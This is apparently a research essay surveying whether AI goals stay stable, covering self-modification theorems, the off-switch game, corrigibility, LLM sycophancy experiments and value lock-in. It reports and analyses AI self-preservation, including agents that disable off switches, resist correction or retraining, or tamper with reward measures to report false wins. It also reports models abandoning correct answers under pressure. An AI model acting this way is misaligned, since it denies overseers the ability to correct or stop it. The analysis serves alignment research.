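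| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects to act on | Value of keeping its goal | Value of typing the command |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedonistic | The goal it will have then | Either its present or its new way of choosing | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its present goal | Its present way of choosing | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | Its present goal | Its new way of choosing | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent types the command because it cares how highly it will rate its situation later. It might then do nothing except make sure nobody changes its goal back. The ignorant agent doesn't realise the command will affect how it plays, so it is indifferent and may type it by accident. The realistic agent sees that its future self would stop trying to win, so it leaves its goal alone.

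Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts out choosing optimally, every later version of itself that it creates will also choose optimally by the original utility function. They conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the effects of its modifications and judges them by its current utility function.

"Harmless" here means harmless to the agent's original goal. If its designers gave it the wrong goal, it will resist their attempts to correct the mistake. The theorem also doesn't cover changes made by others, or rule out the agent tampering with the chess program so that it reports false wins.

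Only one of the two conditions in this result, ignorance, concerns information. An agent with full facts would foresee the effects of its modifications, so it couldn't be ignorant in this sense. But it could still be hedonistic, in which case it would type the command at the first opportunity.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, would deny that an agent like this has given up its final aim. In their view, an agent that tampers with its own measure of success was trying to get a high rating all along, and winning at chess was only a means to that. This is plausible for the hedonistic agent, since it valued high ratings from the start. But its designers would see it play chess well for months and then stop, and knowing that its final aim had never changed would be little comfort to them.

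### Agents that choose slightly badly

The realistic agent always picks the best available option, which no real agent can do. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) examines what happens if the agent's choices are slightly worse than the best. The paper compares agents that choose imperfectly with agents that choose perfectly but have slightly wrong information about the world, what people want, or how much to discount the future.

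Suppose an agent settles for any option whose value is within 0.01 of the best. As before, each turn counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, so the most the agent can expect is 10. It considers a modification that will do no harm for 66 turns and then make the agent completely useless. The loss at that point would be 10, but its present value is only 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, or slightly less than 0.01. The agent can therefore accept the modification.

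In general, the loss after *t* turns can be as large as

ε / γ^(*t*−1),

where ε is the size of the error the agent tolerates and γ is the discount factor, here 0.9. The loss can't exceed the total available, which is 1/(1 − γ). With these numbers, it can reach about 0.1 after 22 turns, 1 after 44 and the full 10 after 66. An agent that cared more about the future would deteriorate more slowly. If γ were 0.99, losing everything would take more than 900 turns.

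Imperfect information does much less damage. If an agent always chooses the option its utility function ranks highest, but that function is off by up to 0.01 in each situation, the agent can lose at most about 2 × 0.01 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.2, and this limit doesn't grow with time. Such an agent acts on a slightly wrong goal, but any further change would look like a mistake when judged by that goal.

These are worst cases. Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent can change anything about itself and that nobody corrects it, and they don't claim that every imperfect agent will decline this fast. Even so, their result distinguishes knowing the facts from choosing carefully, which are conflated in the argument about angels. An agent that knew every fact could still lose its aim by sometimes choosing carelessly, and one with mistaken beliefs could keep its aim indefinitely. An angel would be safe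 from this kind of decline because it never chooses an option it judges to be even slightly worse, which is a claim about its will as much as its knowledge.

### When a goal is a reason to give up that goal

Even a perfectly rational agent may have reason to change its goal. Omohundro lists three exceptions to goal preservation. An agent might want its own utility function to take a particular form, such as always equaling zero. It might delete part of a large utility function to save memory if it didn't expect to need that part. Or it might add a desire for revenge and reveal it to its enemies to deter them from attacking.

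Omohundro calls these cases odd, but Miller and colleagues think the need to influence others could be a common reason for changing goals. In their example, a paperclip maximiser is still weak enough for its programmers to turn it off. It considers promising to look after their interests, but they would expect it to break the promise as soon as it safely could. So it rewrites its utility function to give their wishes as much weight as paperclips.

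Changing its goal can be the best choice even for an agent that cares only about paperclips. Suppose the programmers would probably turn off an AI that kept its original goal, leaving it a 10 per cent chance of surviving to make 1,000 tonnes of paperclips. Its expected output would be 100 tonnes. If it really changed its goal, and the programmers could see that it had, it would have a 90 per cent chance of surviving but would make only 500 tonnes, because it would devote the rest of its effort to the programmers. Its expected output would then be 450 tonnes, so changing its goal is the better choice even by its original goal.

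Later in the story, the AI becomes powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips but no longer wants to. It worries that its earlier self may have hidden a mechanism to restore the old goal, so it searches its own code for one. It protects its new goal for the same reason it once protected the old one.

Miller and colleagues think three conditions will hold in most cases of this kind: the agent expects the change to serve its old goal, it cares how others treat it, and others can at least partly observe its utility function. An agent far more powerful than everyone else would not need to change its goal. If many equally powerful agents were competing to survive, each might give up nearly all of its original goal, and they might all end up with almost the same one.

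In Häggström's version, a stronger AI that cares about ecosystems captures a paperclip maximiser, reads its source code and orders it to care about ecosystems instead. If the captive refuses, the stronger AI will destroy it and every paperclip it finds. If the captive obeys, the stronger AI will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, the size of Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. The captive works out that obeying leads to more paperclips, so it gives up its goal of maximising them.

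The captive's case is a counterexample to the idea that a final aim can never give an agent a reason to replace that aim. The captive lacks the more final aim that Feser's argument requires, but it still gives up its goal because doing so is the best way to achieve it. More information would only make the captive surer that the threat was real, so it wouldn't help the captive keep its goal.

Whether an agent's goal is stable can depend on its decision theory. Häggström says that the example works under causal and evidential decision theory but apparently not under functional decision theory, under which the captive might hold out. Some defenders of functional decision theory recommend it partly because it discourages blackmail. If the stronger AI could see from the captive's code that the captive would refuse, it would have less reason to make the threat.

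### Goals that depend on a mistaken picture of the world

A goal can also become unclear when an agent learns that the world isn't made of the things it thought it was. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) gives the example of an agent that knows only classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its utility function defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, its new description of the world may not mention atoms. In that case the agent no longer knows what its goal means, even though it hasn't found a reason to want something else.

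De Blanc proposes translating the agent's old goal into its new model of the world. He imagines an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Then it discovers that the corridor has five positions.

His method looks for the translation between the two models that best preserves each model's predictions about where the agent's moves will take it and what it will see. A computer search matched the ends of the old corridor with the ends of the new one. It matched the new second and fourth positions with the old second and third, and split the new middle position almost evenly between those two. The agent should therefore still go to the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

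The answer would be less obvious if the agent had wanted to stand in the second position from the left. Under the same translation, the new second position would have a utility of 1. The new middle position, which the agent hadn't known existed, would have a utility of about 0.5, though another reasonable method of translation might give a different number. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says that it isn't practical for large models of the world.

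An agent that had complete information from the beginning would avoid this kind of change, because it would already know the true physics and never have to translate its goal into a better theory. But if its designers had stated the goal in terms of a false theory, the agent would have to decide what they meant before it could pursue the goal. It would then face de Blanc's problem once, at the start, and couldn't solve it just by knowing all of physics.

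### Trusting a successor

An agent that rewrites itself also has to trust the version it creates. Everitt and colleagues mention Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. Such a program has difficulty proving that it can trust a successor that reasons in the same way.

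Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove in a formal system T that the action is safe. It wants to build a faster successor that will follow the same rule. The agent can't check each of the successor's future actions, so it tries to prove that whenever T proves an action safe, the action is safe.

If an agent uses a reliable formal theory T to prove that its actions are safe, it can't also prove in T that every action T proves safe really is safe. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, which says that if T proves "if T proves S, then S is true", T also proves S. So if the agent could prove the general statement about safety, T would prove that every action was safe, including the dangerous ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle in 2013.

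The agent could build a successor that uses a system weaker than T, because T may be strong enough to prove the weaker system reliable. But that successor would need an even weaker system for its own successor, and so on. The agent could also require high confidence instead of proof, which is the kind of trust logical inductors have in their own reasoning.

The obstacle shows a limit of full inference. An agent that had drawn every consequence of T would still lack the general statement it needs, because T doesn't imply it. The agent would have to know in some other way that T was reliable. An agent with full facts would know this, since it would know which of its successor's actions were safe. An angel doesn't face the problem because it has no successors and doesn't rely on proofs.

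Tsvi Benson-Tilsen thinks the focus on proofs and decision theory has obscured a simpler point about reflective stability, which is that a feature of a highly capable mind will survive only if something actively keeps it in place. He argues that such a mind has to keep discovering things, which changes it deeply, and that its goals put pressure on every part of it as it changes. So anyone who wants an AI to continue not killing people has to understand what could preserve that feature. This usefully corrects Omohundro, who assumes that the agent already has a definite goal to protect.

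In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, Goertzel (2024) accepts that advanced systems will change their goals and asks how to limit the pace. He doubts that making part of a system unchangeable would work, because the other parts would find ways around it. He proposes giving the system metagoals, which are goals about how its goals may change. Some metagoals would lead the system to settle on a set of goals, while others would let its goals keep changing gradually.

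He uses the contraction mapping theorem, a result about repeated steps, to show that a system could settle down. Suppose an AI divides its concern between helping people and gaining knowledge, and each revision sets its weight on helping people to half the old weight plus 0.3. A starting weight of 0.2 becomes 0.4, 0.5 and then 0.55, while a starting weight of 1 becomes 0.8, 0.7 and then 0.65. Each revision halves the gap between the two weights, and both approach 0.6, where further revision changes nothing.

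Goertzel describes his arguments as semi-formal and doesn't expect a complete solution. One difficulty is that small changes can add up to a large one. An AI that could change the weight it gives to helping people by at most 0.01 per revision could still lower it from 1 to 0 in a hundred revisions. In some versions of the proposal, the metagoal and the measure of what counts as gradual can also change, which loosens the limit further.

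It is also unclear why the AI would keep the metagoal. Given its present goals, it would usually prefer to stop them from changing at all. If it wants gradual change for its own sake, Häggström could say that this is part of its final aim, and that the aim isn't changing. But such an agent still isn't fixed in any useful sense, because people who relied on its help could find that it had stopped helping them.

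### The off-switch game

Designers who aren't sure they have given an agent the right goal may want it to accept correction or shutdown. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) try to give an agent a reason to do so by leaving it uncertain about its own objective. Their robot's goal is to satisfy the human's preferences, but it doesn't know exactly what they are. It can act at once, switch itself off, or tell the human its plan and let her decide whether to switch it off.

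Suppose the robot thinks its plan has a 60 per cent chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Switching itself off is worth 0. If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2. If it waits and the human reliably stops bad plans and allows good ones, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot therefore prefers to leave the decision to them.

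Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot in this game never loses by deferring to a fully rational human, and that it strictly gains if it thinks the plan could be good or bad. They compare this to Good's result about free evidence, since the robot learns from the human's decision whether the plan is good.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the model by adding a first move in which Nature picks the value of the plan and shows it only to the human. This shows that the robot defers because the human knows the plan's value and it doesn't. If she pressed the switch at random, the robot would have no reason to protect the switch.

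Now suppose the robot knows that the plan is worth +10, and that the human makes the wrong decision one time in ten. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, while acting at once is worth 10, so the robot acts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in general, waiting is optimal for a robot certain of the plan's value only if the human is perfectly rational. For example, they argue that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

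Let *p* be the robot's probability that the plan is good and *e* the human's error rate. With these payoffs, waiting is worth 10(*p* − *e*) and acting at once is worth 10(2*p* − 1), so the robot will wait only if *e* is less than 1 − *p*, its probability that the plan is bad. If the human errs one time in ten, the robot stops deferring once it is more than 90 per cent sure the plan is good.

### When the agent has nothing left to learn

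Yudkowsky calls this difficulty the problem of fully updated deference. An agent that is unsure what people want has a reason to consult them, but only until it has learned everything relevant they could tell it. After that, letting them stop it can only interfere with its goals. An agent with complete information would be in this position from the start.

Even an uncertain agent may prefer information to correction, because its uncertainty gives it a reason to learn from the human but not necessarily to obey her. Suppose the robot could find out whether its plan was good by reading the human's diary. It would then carry out the plan if it was good and drop it if it was bad. This option is also worth 6, and the robot wouldn't have to leave the off switch working.

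Hadfield-Menell and colleagues partly anticipate this. They point out that a robot could know exactly what the human wants but not know some fact that she does, such as that a bridge on its route has collapsed. The robot would then have a good reason to let her stop it. This reply works for any realistic robot, since people will often know things that it doesn't, but it doesn't apply to an agent that has all the facts.

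Designers might instead try to keep the robot permanently uncertain about its objective. But Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent whose utility function is supposed to change as it learns would want to modify itself to stop learning. A designer could avoid this by giving the agent a fixed goal of doing what people want and letting only its beliefs about what they want change. The agent could still lose its uncertainty as it learns, and if it started with bad assumptions, it might become certain of something false.

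A different approach is to make the agent accept correction regardless of what it knows. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues studied this as corrigibility, which roughly means that an agent cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, Soares's group looked for a way to adjust an agent's utility function so that it would let people switch it off but otherwise behave as before. The best the group could achieve was an agent indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off.

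Suppose an agent values continuing to run at 10, and its designers add a reward for being switched off. If the reward is 9, the agent will disable the switch, and if it is 11, the agent will try to get someone to press the switch. Only a reward of exactly 10 makes the agent indifferent. It then has no reason to disable the switch, but also no reason to maintain it or build it into a successor.

An agent could also value being correctable for its own sake. It would keep this value even with complete information, because the value wouldn't depend on ignorance. The agent's tendency to preserve its goals would even help, since it would want to stay correctable. But the designers would have to specify this goal correctly the first time, including what counts as a correction and who may make one, and they wanted an off switch because they doubted they could specify goals correctly.

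*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (August 2026) rejects the framework behind this debate. It argues that living things judge good and bad with many mechanisms that evolved at different times and respond to different situations, so no single utility function can represent their values. It also argues that AI doesn't value its own survival because it lacks the drive of living things to maintain themselves.

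The second argument doesn't refute Omohundro's, because his chess robot resists being turned off in order to keep winning games, not because it loves life. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The first argument is stronger, because the theorems about self-modification and off switches apply only to agents that maximise a utility function. An agent with a looser collection of values might protect some of them and let others drift. Experiments are needed to find out how resistant language models' values are to change.

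### Comparisons between AI and angels

Some writers have compared AI with Aquinas's angels. A *Public Discourse* (2024) essay grants that a language model's instant answers can look like an angel's immediate understanding, and it finds another parallel in Aquinas's view that angels don't really speak to people but only produce the sounds of speech. It concludes that the likeness is misleading, because an angel understands the natures of things and has purposes of its own, while a language model only recombines what people have written. *Artificial Intelligence and Thomistic Angelology* also argues that the difference can't be overcome, since angels don't reason step by step. The *Public Discourse* essay's claim that language models don't reason step by step either is less convincing. A language model acquires its abilities through many small adjustments during training, and it writes its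 answers piece by piece, with each piece depending on the ones before. Whether or not this counts as thinking, a later step can overturn an earlier one, so Aquinas's reason for holding that an angel never changes its mind doesn't apply to a language model.

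## Experiments on changes of mind without new information

Researchers have no fully informed agent to test, but they can check whether an ordinary person or a language model gives a different answer when the facts of a choice stay the same.

Experiments can't settle whether a complete judgement is final. If a subject changes its mind, someone who thinks such judgements are final can say that it had missed an inference or let its attention wander. If it doesn't, it may just be stubborn, or nothing may have challenged its beliefs. But experiments can still show how real agents change their minds without new facts, and some of those ways remain possible for an agent with complete information.

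### Defending a choice one didn't make

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face they found more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. Each person did this 15 times, but three of those times the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, people missed 87 per cent of the swaps at the time, and 70 per cent were still undetected after the experiment. Some people explained their choice by pointing to features found only in the face they had rejected. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that people's reasons for swapped faces were about as certain, specific and emotional as their reasons for faces they had chosen.

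Choice blindness, the failure to notice that one's choice has been swapped for a rejected option, also affects judgements about text. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to pick the better of two AI-written answers and later showed them the one they had rejected as if they had picked it. They missed 91 per cent of the swaps. One participant, who had chosen an answer that traced Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus, then praised the rejected answer as specific and accurate, although it said that Lucifer was a planet.

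People in choice blindness experiments seem to change their minds within seconds, but they may only have accepted a false report about what they chose. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, tested this with 88 people who rated faces on a ten-point scale. They later showed the participants some of their ratings altered by three points, and the participants missed about 41 per cent of the changes. But when participants learned that some ratings were false and tried to recall the originals, they gave the false rating in only 3 per cent of trials. Other experiments have found more effect on preferences. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, describe studies in which people liked the rejected option more just after it was swapped for the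 one they had chosen. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* presents evidence from people's pupils that some of them notice a swap without saying so.

Choice blindness does not undermine the idea that complete judgements are final, because an agent with full attention would remember its choice and notice that it had been switched. But it does make a fluent explanation of a choice much weaker evidence of a settled judgement, because the person giving the explanation may never have made that choice.

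### Liking what one has chosen

Choosing something may also make people like it more. In a design Jack Brehm introduced in 1956, people rate some items, choose between two they rated alike, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating tends to rise and the rejected one's tends to fall. The traditional explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having given up something good, which people relieve by thinking better of what they took. If that is right, choosing something can strengthen the preference for it without any new information.

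Chen and Risen argued in 2010 that the ratings would move apart even if nobody's preferences changed. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* explains the reasoning. Suppose a woman's real liking for two music CDs is 6.5 and 5.5, but her ratings vary a little each time, and today she happens to give both a 6. She picks the first because she likes it more. When she rates them again, her ratings will on average be 6.5 and 5.5, so the gap grows by 1 even though her taste hasn't changed.

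To test this, Chen and Risen had people rate the items twice and choose only afterwards. The ratings still moved apart, even though the choice came too late to affect them. *Cognitive Dissonance Resolution Is Related to Episodic Memory* reports that the ratings moved about as far as in the usual order. Chen and Risen's experiment therefore gave no evidence that choosing changes preferences, and it cast doubt on most earlier studies, which lacked this control.

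*When Flexibility Is Stable* describes an older study by Walster that is harder to explain this way. People chose between jobs and later rated them again. After four minutes, they rated the chosen job lower and the rejected one higher, which Walster attributed to regret. After 15 minutes they showed the usual opposite pattern, and by 90 minutes there was no change either way. Chen and Risen's artefact favours the chosen item at every delay, so it can't produce the four-minute result. But Frey and colleagues found no such reversal when they tested people choosing books at similar intervals. If Walster was right, people can briefly turn against a choice without learning anything about it.

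### Challenging a language model

Language models make better subjects than people in one respect, because a researcher can replay the same conversation with one line removed, or hide a model's first answer so that the model has no record of it.

Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023), in *Are You Sure?*, gave ten models questions from seven tasks and challenged their answers without offering an argument. The models changed 46 per cent of their answers on average, and their accuracy fell by about 17 percentage points. They changed their answers 24 per cent of the time when the challenge was "Are you absolutely certain about that?" and 57 per cent of the time when it was "I don't think so, are you sure?"

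A challenge like this carries a little information, since people often ask whether you're sure because they suspect a mistake. But a model that gave this hint its proper weight shouldn't have become less accurate on average, so these models were giving up correct answers for too little reason.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, studied how a model's earlier answer affects its willingness to change its mind. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a city, and measured its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the two answers. Then they let it answer again, sometimes with its first answer visible and sometimes with it hidden. They also told it what a fictitious second model had answered and how accurate that model was.

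Gemma changed 32.5 per cent of its first answers when it couldn't see them and 13.1 per cent when it could. When it could see its answer and the researchers blanked out the advice, it never changed its mind, and its confidence rose to about 0.21 above what the evidence justified. When the researchers gave it easy questions and showed it wrong answers as its own, it changed them about three-quarters of the time, so it wasn't simply copying. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) likewise reports that models are up to 26 per cent more confident in their own answer than in the same answer from a user.

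Gemma also overreacted to disagreement. Suppose its confidence in an answer is 80 per cent, and an adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to 0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or about 63 per cent, so it should keep its answer. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence moved on average 2.58 times as far as it should have after opposing advice. In this example, a change that large would lower its confidence to about 37 per cent, and it would switch answers.

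Some of the advice came from a source with a stated accuracy of 50 per cent, which is no better than chance on a question with two options. An ideal reasoner would ignore this advice. But when Gemma couldn't see its first answer, it switched more than half the time after such advice if its initial confidence had been below about 0.77. Some of those switches would have happened anyway, because the model picks its answers partly at random.

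### Recalculating and giving in

More recent models differ greatly in how they respond to pressure. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in about 760,000 replayed conversations. They replayed each conversation with and without one line of pushback, to subtract the changes that would have happened anyway. On 240 moral questions, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often when the user stated the opposite opinion, but only 5 points more often when the user mildly doubted the answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict 22 points more often after doubt and 13 points more often after an opposite opinion. Claude Opus 5 didn't change its verdict more often after either.

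The effect of pressure was nearly 40 points larger on close questions, where a model had given different verdicts when asked the same thing repeatedly. We would expect this if the model had no settled view to give up, though some models also changed verdicts they had given 21 times out of 21.

Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems, whose answers they could check. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually responded to a challenge by redoing the calculation. It showed its working in 15 per cent of replies without pushback and in 70 to 91 per cent under most of the polite challenges, and roughly nine in ten of those recalculations reached the correct answer. Haiku 4.5 mostly gave in without showing its working. When the user stated the opposite answer, it abandoned correct answers more often than wrong ones.

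Sonnet and Haiku changed their answers for different reasons, which a count of changed answers would miss. Sonnet was drawing a new inference from facts it already had, as Logan did when he worked out that he preferred Melville to Goethe. An agent that had already drawn every inference could not change its answer this way. Haiku gave in to whoever objected, and a model that does this might do so even if it had drawn every inference. We infer this difference from what the models wrote, which may not reflect how they arrived at their answers.

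Thinking again helps less when a model lacks the fact it needs. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) took 81 trivia questions that a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, still got wrong after being asked again. Asking several more times corrected two answers, and starting a new conversation corrected none. Supplying the right answer corrected between 75 and 95 per cent, depending on the phrasing. Telling the model it was wrong without offering an alternative could make it drop correct answers, but did little to correct wrong ones.

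Wu also tested choice blindness in language models by telling fifteen of them that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Nine almost always objected, but they could still read what they had written. When Wu removed their reasons from the conversation, the share of false reports that DeepSeek-R1 accepted rose from 1.5 to 52 per cent. When Wu reported the models' choices correctly but pressed them to change, the typical model changed its choice 91 per cent of the time. A model can therefore abandon a choice when someone objects, even if it has been told correctly what it chose.

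### Reconsidering a strategy or a preference

In these experiments, someone else prompts the model to reconsider. Lucassen and colleagues studied what happens when a model examines its own plans. A good problem-solver has to notice when an approach is failing and return to its larger goal. They worried that a model skilled at this might one day also reconsider the aims that had kept it safe.

In a 2024 experiment, researchers told GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to solve quadratic equations by factoring, and to switch to the quadratic formula only if necessary. They interrupted the models at intervals and asked whether a different approach would be better. GPT-4 became more likely to answer yes shortly before the point where it switched, which suggests that it switched methods when it would have endorsed switching on reflection. GPT-3.5-turbo showed no such pattern.

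They also asked the models which cards they would rather have in the game Dominion, and looked for cycles in the models' preferences. GPT-4 had far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo. When shown a cycle, GPT-4 always chose to remove it, and GPT-3.5-turbo didn't. The paper's abstract describes this as an increase in preference instability. It would be clearer to say that GPT-4 had more consistent preferences and was more willing to correct the remaining inconsistencies.

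Lucassen and colleagues call their results very preliminary, and neither test involved a final aim. Factoring and the quadratic formula are both ways of solving the equation, and a player who revises her preferences among cards still wants to win the game. A model could therefore pass both tests without questioning its final aim.

Researchers have since measured models' preferences on a wider range of subjects. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and found that larger models had fewer preference cycles and their choices fitted a utility function better. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, set a harder test. A model that prefers a clean river to a new library should also prefer an even cleaner river to that library. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and asked models to choose between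 each version and each of 30 fixed alternatives. A model passed if improving an outcome never made the model less likely to choose it.

| Model | Passed without reasoning first | Passed after reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

This is a strict test, since a single small dip across the seven versions counts as a failure. Even so, letting a model reason helped more than making it larger. The table doesn't show that unlimited reasoning would eliminate the failures. Reasoning can remove inconsistencies that come from not thinking, but a model may have other kinds, just as Ruth could think about her two jobs forever without finding that one was better.

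### Rewording the question

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) offered 30 models choices between short-term and long-term options, then listed the same options in the opposite order. For delays of one to five years, models from several families gave the same answer less than half the time. Answers that depend on how a question is presented are hardly preferences. Discounting can also reverse a preference between an earlier and a later reward, but only as time passes, whereas here only the order of the options changed.

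Other preferences are more stable. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested four models on 262 questions such as whether to move a dog or an unframed watercolour out of the rain first. Rewording the questions had no statistically reliable effect on how often the models put the living creature first. The options may explain the difference, since most people would also find it easier to choose between a dog and a painting than between two dates.

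*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that a single model may have several preference rankings and choose by different ones on different occasions. If so, a changed answer may reflect a switch between existing rankings rather than a revision of any of them. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) likewise reports that the setting in which people use a model changes the preferences it expresses.

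Researchers face a similar problem with people. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) found that people's moral preferences shifted from one session to another, and argued that some of these shifts may be real changes of view while others are not. Chen and Risen's criticism also applies here, because two different answers show that a person has changed her mind only if they differ by more than her answers normally vary.

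### Changes made by training

A model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds, stay the same during a conversation. A model that backs down today will therefore normally start from its old position in a new conversation tomorrow. Further training does change the weights.

Laban and colleagues trained one model on artificial conversations like those in their tests, which reduced its loss of accuracy under challenge by 60 per cent. The model became firmer through the researchers' training rather than by reflecting on its habit of giving in. Training may also create the habit. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models trained only to predict text rarely gave up correct answers under a bare challenge, but did so after the later training that turns them into assistants.

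Retraining is outside interference, so complete information wouldn't protect a model from it. The theory of goal preservation predicts that a model might resist retraining, and some models have acted to keep their existing values from being trained away. But a model that resists other people's attempts to change its values might still change them itself after thinking them over.

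## History and forecasts of value lock-in

People sometimes want to change the values their society enforces but can't. Such values may be locked in without being reflectively stable, since the people who live by them would not choose to keep them. People can also be happy with their values and still lose them, so values can be locked in, reflectively stable, both, or neither.

| | Others can still overturn the values | The values are locked in |
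| --- | --- | --- |
| People who live by them would keep them | The religion of the Cathars in medieval France | A regime that has designed its subjects to approve of it |
| People who live by them would revise them | The protection of slavery that the US Congress proposed in 1861 | A permanent dictatorship that its subjects secretly hate |

Three of these cases come from William MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025). In 1209 Pope Innocent III began a crusade against the Cathars, a dissenting Christian sect. It killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 their religion had disappeared from Europe, although nobody had needed to convince them that it was false. MacAskill uses the regime in *The Handmaid's Tale* as an example of a hated one. He thinks a dictator with advanced AI would more probably design subjects who approved of him, and so would not need to spy on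 them. A hated dictator may be content with his own values, so the same values can be reflectively stable for him but not for the people he rules.

The National Archives' *Unratified Amendments* (2020) describes how Congress proposed the Corwin amendment to keep the southern states in the Union. It would have barred any later amendment letting Congress abolish slavery within a state. The Senate passed it by 24 votes to 12, exactly the two-thirds it needed. Too few states ratified it, and in 1865 the country instead adopted an amendment abolishing slavery. This reversal involved more than Congress reconsidering, since 11 states had by then seceded and fought a civil war.

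### Why earlier attempts failed

*AGI and Lock-in*, written for Forethought by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, examines why governments that wanted to last forever did not. Foreigners often destroyed them. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after 12 years, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies conquered it. Outsiders can also unsettle a regime by example. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier. This is closer to an ordinary change of mind than conquest is, because the party members learned something.

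Rulers also grow old and die, and their successors may want something different. Caplan considers such successions by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. However, Anders Sandberg has estimated that without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. Both could be right if most dictators lose power for other reasons, but the deaths of the few who die in office allow large changes in policy.

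New technology can favour new values. Farming brought people together in larger groups and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. A regime's own people may also overthrow it, either because the army joins them or because they are strong enough to win without it.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman don't claim that this list is complete, but they use it to argue that past instability is weak evidence about a future in which these causes no longer operate. The record does suggest that permanently destroying a set of values is easier than preserving one. Innocent III succeeded against the Cathars, but no government has yet kept its own values unchanged for anything close to the length of time that lock-in usually implies.

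### A clause that nobody may amend

Some drafters try to lock in values by including provisions that make parts of a constitution unamendable. Roznai (2017), in *Towards A Theory of Constitutional Unamendability*, found such provisions in 17 per cent of constitutions enacted between 1789 and 1944 and in 53 per cent of those enacted between 1989 and 2013.

Garlicki and Roznai's *Introduction* (2019) calls Article 79(3) of the German Basic Law of 1949 perhaps the most famous example of a limit on constitutional amendment. Its drafters wrote it after the Weimar Constitution had failed. Germany's parliament can amend most of the Basic Law by a two-thirds vote in both chambers, but Article 79(3) prohibits amendments that affect the division of the country into states, the states' part in legislation, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity and democracy (Constitute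 Project, *Germany 1949 (rev. 2014)*).

Article 79(3) doesn't list itself among the things it protects. Read literally, it would let parliament delete the clause first and then amend whatever it had protected. Roznai (2014) says that most unamendable provisions have this gap and that in practice legislatures can amend them. I-CONnect's *The Unamendable Corwin Amendment* suggests the Corwin amendment may have had it too. A court could still block this, since courts in countries such as India and Brazil can strike down constitutional amendments.

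Roznai compares the puzzle to the old question of whether an all-powerful being can bind itself. If the power to amend a constitution is supreme, it is hard to see how an earlier use of that power could limit a later one. He answers that the people delegate this power to a legislature and can attach conditions to it, while remaining free to make a new constitution themselves. An unamendable clause can therefore bind a parliament without preventing a revolution. France's constitution of 1791 ruled out amendments for ten years, but the monarchy it established fell within a year.

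### How advanced AI could hold a goal fixed

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove the old causes of instability. They define AGI as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. They focus on whether people with enough power could do this if they wanted to, and say much less about whether anyone will.

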